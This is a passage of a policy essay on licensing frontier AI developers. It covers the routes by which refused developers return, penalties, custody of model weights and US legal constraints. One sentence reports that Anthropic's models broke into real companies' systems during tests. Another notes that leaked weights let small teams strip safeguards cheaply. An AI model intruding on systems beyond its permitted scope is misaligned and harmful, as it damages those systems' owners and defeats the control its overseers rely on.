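In the year after misconduct, 48% of advisers left their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left after misconduct found another job in the industry within a year, compared with 52% of leavers with no recent misconduct, so the record made surprisingly little difference to finding a new job. Overall, about a quarter of advisers left the industry in the year after misconduct, compared with 9% of other advisers.

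Compared with colleagues who had left the same firm at the same time, the advisers who returned joined smaller firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less. Their new employers also had more advisers with misconduct records, and firms like these were less likely to get rid of someone for a new offence. Egan and colleagues call this "matching on misconduct". It matters because past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

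Fired police officers find it harder to return to policing. In *The Wandering Officer*, Grunwald and Rappaport used employment records for 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 Florida agencies over 30 years. Of the officers whose last agency had fired them, 17% later found another full-time police job in the state, compared with 39% of officers who left with no firing on their record. The fired officers also took longer to find a new police job and tended to join smaller agencies with less money.

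Of the fired officers who returned, 18.4% were fired from their next job, compared with 8.7% of experienced officers who had never been fired and 10.5% of rookies. The gap remained when Grunwald and Rappaport compared them with officers hired within 50 miles and 90 days of them. Their new agencies may have watched them more closely, but Grunwald and Rappaport doubt that this is the main reason for the gap.

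Being fired also seemed to hurt an officer's job prospects only briefly. Fired officers who found another police job and later left it voluntarily had a 43% chance of being hired again, slightly higher than officers no agency had ever fired. Yet officers with an old firing were still more likely than others to be fired from their next job (14.7%).

The 44% and 17% aren't directly comparable. Egan and colleagues counted new jobs anywhere in the United States, and some of the advisers they studied had probably left by choice. Grunwald and Rappaport counted only Florida jobs, so an officer who went to work in Georgia would appear to have left policing. It is fairer to compare each group with other people who left jobs in the same occupation. By that measure, advisers with recent misconduct found new work at 85% of the usual rate, and fired officers at 44%.

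Public records weren't enough to keep the advisers out, even though any employer or customer could look them up. Florida has a stronger measure for police officers, decertification, which bars them from working for any agency in the state. Grunwald and Rappaport knew of no job in their data that a decertified officer had held. But the bar applies only to officers Florida decertifies, and other states may not hear about them. Georgia, for example, decertified 562 officers in 2015 and reported none of them to the national database. Connecticut goes further than Florida and bans its agencies from hiring officers whom another agency has fired.

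FINRA can also suspend or bar financial advisers, but it did so to only about 700 of more than 650,000 in 2015. If an AI licensor only published its reasons for refusing a developer, rivals could still hire the managers responsible, and a rival short of experienced people might do so.

### Companies that return under new names

American hauliers must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. Some with bad safety records close down and register again as new companies, which the trade calls chameleon carriers. The Government Accountability Office, which carries out audits for Congress, searched for new applicants whose details matched those of an existing haulier with a reason to hide, such as a history of safety violations (*Motor Carrier Safety*, 2012).

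GAO found 759 suspected chameleons among new applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of these, 18% had been involved in a severe crash, compared with 6% of other new applicants. GAO counted 217 deaths and 3,561 injuries in crashes involving such hauliers between 2005 and 2010, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. Some suspects may have been innocent, because proving that a company was a chameleon required an investigation and a legal process. At the time, the FMCSA looked for chameleons mainly among bus companies and household movers, which made up 2% of new applicants.

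The government then tried to stop hauliers from hiding a bad record. Rules and legislation from 2012 prohibited them from using common owners, managers or relatives to do so. By February 2016 the FMCSA was screening every new applicant with a method like GAO's.

But matching software can only produce a list of suspects, and somebody has to act on it. Mondaq's *Chameleon Carriers* calls enforcement of the prohibition so far "essentially nonexistent". According to FreightWaves' *Inside hotshot trucking's ghost fleets*, the agency handles well over 150,000 new registrations a year and can't audit a meaningful share of them during their 18-month probation. A haulier in trouble can let its registration number lapse and apply for another.

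Vehicles are harder to disguise than companies. FreightWaves traced 32 hauliers that had declared 38 vehicles in total, but roadside inspectors had recorded 6,082 different ones. Inspectors had stopped one Ford pickup 15 times under seven hauliers' numbers.

The government is still trying to keep chameleon carriers out. Benesch's *FMCSA MOTUS Implementation* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that applicants have had to provide a government identity document and a facial scan since May. FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026) describes a bill that would let the transport secretary immediately inactivate certain registration numbers. A draft amendment from the House Transportation Committee (2026) would have GAO estimate how many chameleon carriers are now on the roads.

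An AI licensor would find this route much easier to close. With about ten applicants, it could investigate every new one properly, and nobody could raise the money for a frontier training run and hire a few hundred specialists without attracting attention. It would still have to examine owners and managers, because a new company has no record of its own. It could also track equipment, as the roadside inspectors do. If chips that had belonged to a refused developer turned up in a new applicant's data centre, the licensor could investigate whether the two were connected.

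### When displacement cancels the benefit

The earlier illustration of screening assumed that developers who came back were no more dangerous than before. They might be more dangerous, for example if they moved somewhere with no inspectors. Let *s* be the share of unfit activity that the licensor refuses, *d* the share of this that returns, and *m* how dangerous it is when it returns, relative to before. Refusals remove *s* of the danger, but *s* × *d* × *m* comes back. The net reduction is therefore

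*s*(1 − *d* × *m*).

Suppose the licensor refuses 70% of unfit activity and 40% of the refused activity returns (both figures are assumed). If the returning activity is as dangerous as before, licensing reduces the danger by 42%. If it is twice as dangerous, the reduction is 14%, and if it is three times as dangerous, licensing *increases* the danger by 14%.

Licensing breaks even when *d* × *m* equals 1. If 40% of the refused activity returns, licensing breaks even when that activity is two and a half times as dangerous as before. If 20% returns, licensing still does some good as long as the activity is less than five times as dangerous.

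The break-even point doesn't depend on *s*, the share refused, so a licensor on the wrong side of it can't fix the problem by getting better at spotting unfit developers. If returning activity were three times as dangerous, raising *s* from 70% to 90% would take the increase in danger from 14% to 18%. The licensor would have to close some of the routes before better screening could help.

The rehiring studies give some idea of *d*. If people returned at the advisers' rate of 44% and were no more dangerous than before, refusing 70% would reduce the danger by 39%. At the fired officers' rate of 17%, the reduction would be 58%.

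None of the three studies measures *m*, because each compares those who returned with other people or companies rather than with their own past. GAO's suspects had severe crashes three times as often as other newcomers, but they may have had them just as often before they changed their names, in which case *m* would be 1. The advisers moved to firms that were more tolerant of misconduct, which is some reason to expect a higher *m* for them.

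The formula also leaves out how a refusal affects the other developers. Refusing a licence could still be worthwhile if it sent one developer abroad but frightened the other nine into improving their security.

### Chips, data centres and cloud customers

A company refused a licence would need tens of thousands of advanced chips to return to the frontier as an independent developer. Nvidia designs most of these chips, while Google and Amazon design their own. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones for all three, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. If these few suppliers cooperated with the licensor's government, the licensor could make it very difficult for an unlicensed developer to buy a new cluster.

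A large cluster also uses so much electricity that the power company would know about it. Assuming each chip and its share of the cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, 25,000 chips would draw 35 megawatts, about as much as 29,000 American homes.

Controls on new sales wouldn't affect the chips that a refused developer already owned. The developer could keep using them secretly, lease them to a friendly company or ship them abroad, unless somebody took custody of them. The licensor would need a register of large clusters and inspectors to check that the chips were at their registered locations. ControlAI's compute licence would provide much of this.

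The developer could also rent chips from a cloud company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later. The rule would not have covered American developers, so a licensing law would need checks on domestic customers too.

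Such checks need not affect many people. Renting 25,000 chips for 116 days would cost about $140 million at the price assumed earlier, and cloud companies already know customers of that size fairly well. The harder case is a developer that rents 5,000 chips from each of five providers through five subsidiaries. Each order would look modest by itself, so providers would have to report orders of that size to one office that could identify the common owner and add the orders together. Training across distant sites is slower and more awkward, but possible.

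Cloud companies also have mixed motives. If the assumed $140 million order earned a 40% profit, turning it away would cost the provider $56 million. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the fine for accepting the order would have to exceed about $220 million to outweigh that profit. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, so a cloud company might also check its partner's rivals more thoroughly than its partner. The licensor should therefore check a sample of orders itself.

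### Moving abroad or working from an older model

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that even if some countries impose strict rules, more permissive ones will probably remain. An American developer refused a licence could look for a country with cheap power, rich investors and little scrutiny. It would lose employees who didn't want to move, and perhaps its American customers. It would also still need chips. The United States has used export controls since 2022 to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, though smugglers have got some through.

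Refusing a developer a licence can send resources abroad even if the developer stays. When it stops selling its model, its customers may switch to a foreign one, and their money will then pay for training elsewhere. RUSI expected something similar after the sudden withdrawal of Fable.

Many of the foreign substitutes are Chinese models with downloadable weights. RUSI's cybersecurity comparison showed that how far such models lag behind the frontier depends on the task. If the lag were eight months (an assumed figure), and the length of tasks that AI could do kept doubling every four months, the open models would manage tasks a quarter as long as the frontier models could. With a 12-month lag, they would manage tasks an eighth as long. Refusing one developer a licence would then delay a given capability by eight or 12 months, but wouldn't prevent it.

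Model weights can be copied, so thousands of people can run the same stolen model, whereas an engineer can work for only one company at a time. This means *d* for this route could be greater than 1. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. They add that a small team with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply.

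A developer that expected to be refused a licence might publish its model weights first, out of spite or to please its users. The licensor could forbid publication while an application was pending and hold managers personally liable for breaches. But no order could recall the files once they were published, so good security before the decision matters more than later penalties.

Training below the threshold is legal and gets easier every year. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If we assume that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a developer refused a licence could stay just below 10²⁶ operations and, after about a year, lawfully match a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations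 today. Under ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, it would have to wait about two years longer. By then it would still be behind the frontier, and the world would have had time to prepare for a model that capable.

### Barring a company or barring its people

An organisation licence covers a company, so a refusal leaves the company's employees free to work elsewhere. California, where several frontier developers are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The employees would also have little trouble finding jobs. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered to take them all. The board gave way within days, but almost the whole organisation could have moved to another company.

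Refusing a developer a licence achieves much less if its staff move together to one licensed company than if they scatter. Suppose the developer has 300 engineers. If five licensed rivals with 3,000 employees each hire 60 of them, the newcomers will make up about 2% of each workforce and will probably adopt their new employer's habits. If all 300 join a licensed company of 300 people, along with their old managers, the refused developer can more or less carry on under that company's licence.

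A rule that covered only company purchases could miss a licence holder hiring a large group from a refused developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to license its models without buying the company. Britain's competition authority decided it could still review the deal as a merger, and then cleared it. An AI licensor could take the same view of such hiring and reopen the holder's licence whenever it happened.

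The licensor could also bar individuals, much as Florida decertifies police officers. The case is strongest for owners and senior managers. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was about 40% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record of it, though this doesn't prove that the executives caused it. After a hearing on his own conduct, a manager who had lied to the licensor could lose the right to run or control any frontier developer for, say, five years.

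Barring every employee would be unfair, since most would have had no part in the decisions that led to the refusal of a licence. It would also be unwise, because engineers with no lawful job at home would have more reason to go abroad, and anyone who knew of a serious fault would risk their career by reporting it.

### Adding up the routes

If there are several routes, the licensor can calculate *d* × *m* for each and add the results. All the figures in this table are assumed.

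| Route | Share returning (*d*) | Relative danger (*m*) | *d* × *m* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Staff join licensed rivals | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Owners buy a licensed developer | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| New company under another name | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Move abroad | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Stolen or published weights | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Training below the threshold | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.65 | | 0.70 |

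If the licensor refused 70% of unfit activity, the danger would fall by 21%. Nearly two-thirds of the refused activity would return, but much of it in safer hands or on a smaller scale.

If the licensor also barred all the staff, and half of those who would have joined licensed rivals went abroad while the rest left the industry, the total would rise to 0.85 and the benefit would halve to about 10%. If the licensor left the staff alone but the share returning through stolen or published weights tripled to 0.15, the total would reach 1 and the benefit would disappear. Strict customer checks that halved the shares returning under new names and abroad would raise the benefit from the original 21% to about 31%. On these figures, a licensor with a limited budget should spend it on protecting weights and tracking chips before trying to control where ordinary engineers work next.

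## What changes because developers are commercial companies

A developer that lost its licence would lose only the permission to train. It would keep its model weights, chips, contracts and, for a while at least, its staff. When a mayor loses an election, her successor takes over the office, the budget and the power to sign contracts, but no successor would take over from the developer to serve the people who rely on its models.

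The people who can punish a company are also unlike voters. They are its customers and shareholders, and most of the people an escaped model could harm are neither. Customers buy a model for what it does for them, and big customers count for more than small ones. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied 36% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and 21% in the third, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Shareholders have votes, but at Anthropic these decide little. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters and a trust generally appoints most of the board. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

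### The licence as a bond

A licence can still discipline a company, much as a deposit disciplines a tenant. Let *G* be what a developer gains each year by cutting corners, *V* the value of its licence, and *p* the yearly chance that cutting corners costs it the licence. The threat of losing the licence deters the developer when

*p* × *V* > *G*.

Suppose a developer's licence is worth $500 billion and cutting corners saves the developer $15 billion a year. The threat of revocation then deters it from cutting corners if the chance of losing the licence for doing so is above 3% a year.

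That is harder to achieve than it sounds, because *p* is the chance that the licensor finds out multiplied by the chance that it then revokes the licence. If it discovers the corner-cutting in one year out of five, it has to be willing to revoke in more than 15% of those cases.

*V* is also smaller than the company's market value if the company could keep selling its existing models or train new ones abroad. Nobody has measured *G*, but Anthropic has estimated one part of it. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German stock-market article, gives revenue of $33.2 billion, which would make that share $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic blocks or restricts such customers after investigating them and expects the share to fall. A company that investigated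 more slowly would earn more from them.

The gain from speed could be far larger, and might even exceed *V* for a developer that expected to build a decisive technology first.

The threat of revocation can fail to deter even ordinary corner-cutting when a licence is very valuable. Officials would be less willing to revoke it because more hospitals would lose their software and more pension funds would lose money. Suppose that a developer's yearly gain from cutting corners is always 3% of its licence's value, and that the licensor discovers the corner-cutting one year in five. If the licensor would revoke a $50 billion licence in half of those cases, the developer has a 10% chance of losing it each year. It risks an expected $5 billion to gain $1.5 billion, so the threat works. If the licensor would revoke a $2 trillion licence in only one case in 50, the yearly chance falls to 0.4%, and the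 developer risks an expected $8 billion to gain $60 billion.

### What banks do when their charters are valuable

Economists have tested a similar idea on banks, which need a charter to take deposits. Deposit insurance encourages banks to take risks, since a bank keeps the gains while the insurer covers much of the loss. Yet American banks were fairly cautious for decades before becoming riskier in the 1980s. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) argues that limits on competition had made their charters too valuable to risk losing, until deregulation reduced that value.

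Keeley compared the market value of each bank's assets with the value recorded in its accounts. A high ratio suggested that investors were also paying for a profitable charter. Banks with higher ratios held more capital against losses and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer.

Later work complicated this finding. Boyd and De Nicoló pointed out in 2005 that a bank with few competitors can also charge borrowers more, which pushes them into riskier projects. Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu argued that a profitable bank can borrow more easily and may use the money for risky side bets. They had in mind the 2008 crisis, when some very profitable banks lost heavily on such bets.

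If Keeley is right, a licensor could make developers more careful by issuing few licences and letting the holders earn high profits. That would come uncomfortably close to creating the protected industry Wheeler warned about. The licensor would also need to watch for developers nearing bankruptcy.

The banking evidence probably makes the bond model look more effective than it would be for AI developers. A reckless bank can run out of money, which leaves officials little choice but to revoke its charter. An AI developer that cuts corners may be very profitable, so it would lose its licence only if officials chose to revoke it.

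### What happened after Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen is the best-known case of a government destroying a large professional firm. It employed about 85,000 people worldwide and was one of the five firms that audited most large American companies, including the energy company Enron. In the autumn of 2001, as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started asking about Enron's accounts, Andersen's staff destroyed documents about their work for the company. Prosecutors charged the whole firm in March 2002, and clients started to leave before the trial. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June. The SEC doesn't let convicted felons audit public companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August.

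By the time the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, almost nothing was left of the firm. The Court ruled that the trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen's staff knew they were doing wrong.

Much of Andersen's business moved with its partners, who joined the four remaining large auditors, often in groups, and took staff and clients with them. Some of its tax partners founded a new firm that later adopted the Andersen name. A multinational that wanted a large auditor now had four to choose from, or fewer if one of them already worked for a rival or sold consulting to the multinational.

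Prosecutors treated the next large auditor differently. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had helped clients evade tax with fraudulent shelters, prosecutors agreed to postpone and eventually drop the case if the firm paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Such agreements became common. In 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some financial institutions had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them.

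The fear that a conviction will destroy a company may have been exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff, in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. But Andersen's conviction ended its right to do business, which convictions don't usually do. Revoking an organisation licence would end that right directly, so Andersen is a closer comparison than the companies Markoff studied.

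Criminal charges against an AI developer would not stop its models from writing software, whereas charges against Andersen, an auditor, undermined the investor trust its clients were paying for. However, many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If they feared losing access, some might leave when the licensor opened an inquiry, before it had proved anything. Public vetting would make such departures more likely, which is a reason to reach decisions quickly.

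### Investors, suppliers and the cost of waiting

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq. It raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the opening price valued the company at about $2 trillion. Many savers now own a small part of a frontier developer, and a licensor that refused it a licence would face complaints from them.

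The October opinion piece in Common Dreams that called for licensing had urged Congress to block such share sales until the developer had a federal licence. It warned that pension and index funds would otherwise become a huge constituency against slowing AI development. Congress did not act before the sale. OpenAI has yet to list, so the proposal could still affect it.

Anthropic has also promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. It redacted the total in its public filing, so estimates differ. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that Reuters based its figure of at least $518 billion over a decade on an earlier draft, while MarketWatch's figure of up to $807 billion includes spending that may never happen. Reuters reported that about 80% of its figure is spending that Anthropic can't cancel or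 must pay whether or not it uses the computing. That comes to $414 billion, or about $41 billion a year if spread evenly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, a pace of $68 billion a year. If losing its licence halved that to $34 billion, its revenue wouldn't cover these payments alone.

The company therefore needs to keep growing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. The company could reduce its commitments, because from early 2027 either side can cancel the SpaceXAI deals, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice.

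Developers get much of their growth from new models. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Ball argues that a developer recovers a significant part of a model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins fall. If that period lasted 20 weeks (an assumed figure) and rivals didn't also delay, a six-week delay for safety work would use up 30% of it.

Ordinary shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, so they have to exert pressure in other ways. A falling share price makes employees' shares worth less and may lead some employees to join a rival. Amodei has said that Anthropic would like to borrow, and lenders can set conditions that shareholders can't. The company has warned that slower growth could strain its cash and increase the risk of defaulting on its financing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The founders together own about 10%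 of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the sale price, which gives them a reason to fear losing a licence and an equally strong reason to release the next model.

### Anthropic's delays in 2026

Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. On the day of Anthropic's IPO, he promised to take as long as necessary over safety, writing, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

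Some evidence suggests that he meant it. After its models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and its riskier training exercises. Eleven days after the listing, it announced that it was postponing its next model's training to January and would wait longer if its security still wasn't good enough. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

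The company's shares rose 15.9% that day, adding about $190 billion to its value. They may have risen for other reasons, such as rumours of strong November sales and the company's addition to widely followed share indices, so we can infer little from the rise about what investors thought of the delay. It is still evidence against the idea that any delay would cause a panic.

But the delay may have cost Anthropic fairly little. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, and it runs all its work on one shared pool of chips. Chips that aren't training the next model can earn money by serving customers, so the company can still pay its suppliers. It also had about $131 billion in hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's account. A year's delay, or one that rivals didn't share, would be a much harder test. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic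 would not slow down alone, but in November it did, by a few weeks.

The most useful lesson for a licensor may be that a developer can survive a short interruption to training, so officials might actually impose a suspension of two or three months as a penalty.

### Penalties short of closure

The following penalties would all leave the company in existence.

| Penalty | Fault it suits | Who holds the weights | Main weakness |
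|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the licence | A specific fault, such as weak security | The company | Inspectors have to keep checking |
| Suspension of new training | Repeated safety failures | The company, under inspection | It can keep improving old models unless the order forbids that |
| A cap on computing power | Growth that has outrun safety work | The company | Better methods get more from the same chips |
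| An imposed manager | A board that can't control its executives | The company, with the manager controlling access | Few outsiders could do the job |
| Removal of executives | Dishonesty by particular people | The company | Those removed may keep their votes |
| Forced sale | An unfit owner | The buyer | The likeliest buyers are rivals |

A smaller penalty can deter more than revocation if officials are more willing to use it. In the earlier example of the $500 billion licence, suppose a fault is discovered one year in five. If the licensor would revoke in 2% of cases, the company's expected loss is $2 billion a year. If it would impose a cap costing the company $30 billion in 60% of cases, the expected loss is $3.6 billion. Neither outweighs the assumed gain of $15 billion. The cap would do so only if discovery were much more likely. With inspectors inside the company who discovered the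 fault 90% of the time, the expected loss from the cap would be $16.2 billion, slightly more than the gain.

The cap has a good precedent. Staff at the bank Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, and in 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The bank stayed open, and the Fed kept the cap until June 2025. An AI licensor could similarly bar a developer from adding computing power until it had fixed its security, which would give shareholders a reason to want the problems fixed.

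Removal was also used at Wells Fargo, where a banking regulator barred the former chief executive, John Stumpf, from the industry for life. An order removing an Anthropic founder from management might achieve little if he could still use his share of the 50.1% to choose a loyal successor, so it would have to cover his votes too. Imposing a manager, as at Crown, would avoid having to find a permanent chief executive at once.

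A forced sale is harder to carry out. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app TikTok by January 2025 or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the parties didn't complete a deal until January 2026. The app had about 170 million American users, which may explain the reluctance to shut it down. An AI developer worth $1 trillion or more would also be hard to sell because few companies could afford it. Among them are Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which already have AI businesses.

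### Who should hold the weights?

If a licensor revoked a licence, it would have to decide what happened to the company's finished models. A company that kept its weights could go on serving customers, but it could also train the models further in secret or send a copy abroad. If a government agency took the models, officials would have an incentive to find developers unfit, because they would gain a valuable model each time. A licensed rival could run the models competently, but would learn its competitor's methods. Deletion couldn't be reversed if the company won its appeal, and it would destroy evidence that investigators might need.

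Dividing control might be better. The weights could stay encrypted in the cloud company's data centre, where customers would still use the model. Nobody could copy or retrain it without two keys, one held by the developer and the other by a court-appointed trustee. The trustee would also have to inspect the big cloud companies, since they compete with the developers they host.

Bank regulators have a comparable arrangement. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation takes it over, often on a Friday, and either sells it or runs it so that depositors can use their money on Monday. Officials are willing to close banks partly because customers lose so little. If a licensor had a tested plan for keeping a developer's models running, its threat to revoke the licence would be more credible, which would raise *p* in the bond calculation.

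The Common Dreams piece proposed that the licensor's power to pause training should override take-or-pay contracts, under which developers pay suppliers for computing even if they don't use it. Developers would then have one less reason to resist a pause, but suppliers would bear the loss and would probably charge more in advance.

### What American courts would allow

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a law before officials could create such a system, because courts now expect clear authorisation for decisions of such importance. They also warn that the usual federal rulemaking procedures may be too slow for AI.

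The Constitution requires due process before the government takes away property, and courts generally treat a licence that somebody already holds as property for this purpose. A first-time applicant has a weaker claim because it only hopes to get one. At renewal, the strength of the holder's claim depends largely on the wording of the statute. Congress could provide that a licence gives no right to another term, as it did for broadcasters.

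Due process sometimes allows a regulator to act before holding a hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but required a prompt one afterwards. An AI licensor could probably stop a dangerous training run on the same terms.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, would also help licence holders. If a holder applies for renewal on time, its old licence normally continues until the agency decides, as RKO's did. Before revoking a licence, an agency must usually give the holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem. It need do neither if the misconduct was wilful or if public health, safety or the public interest requires otherwise.

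Property law matters most for the weights. The government has to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, but not usually when a regulation merely makes a business less valuable. Refusing permission to train would therefore probably not require compensation, but seizing weights might. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the US Supreme Court ruled that the government owed compensation for taking part of a farmer's raisin crop. Compensation for weights could be much larger.

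Giving the weights to a rival would be even riskier, because the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). But it also held that a company had no claim to compensation if it knew how officials could use its data when it gave them the data. Congress would therefore be wise to write the rules on custody into every licence from the start, though a court might still object to a condition that let the government give away the whole product.

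Developers would also argue that licensing restricts speech. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed a licence to publish his encryption program. The trial court accepted that his code was speech. The appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and a model's weights look more like the second kind. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, so the question remains open. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing scheme with adequate procedural safeguards even if the weights are protected. They expect a law that stopped researchers from publishing their findings to be much harder to defend, because the government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable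 danger.

A developer would have a better case if it could show that officials had refused it a licence because of its opinions. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the gun-rights group sue a New York regulator who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop the group because of its views. Given its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic could make a similar argument if the present administration refused it a licence. The licensor would then need evidence that Anthropic was unfit and that it had judged Anthropic's rivals by the same standard.
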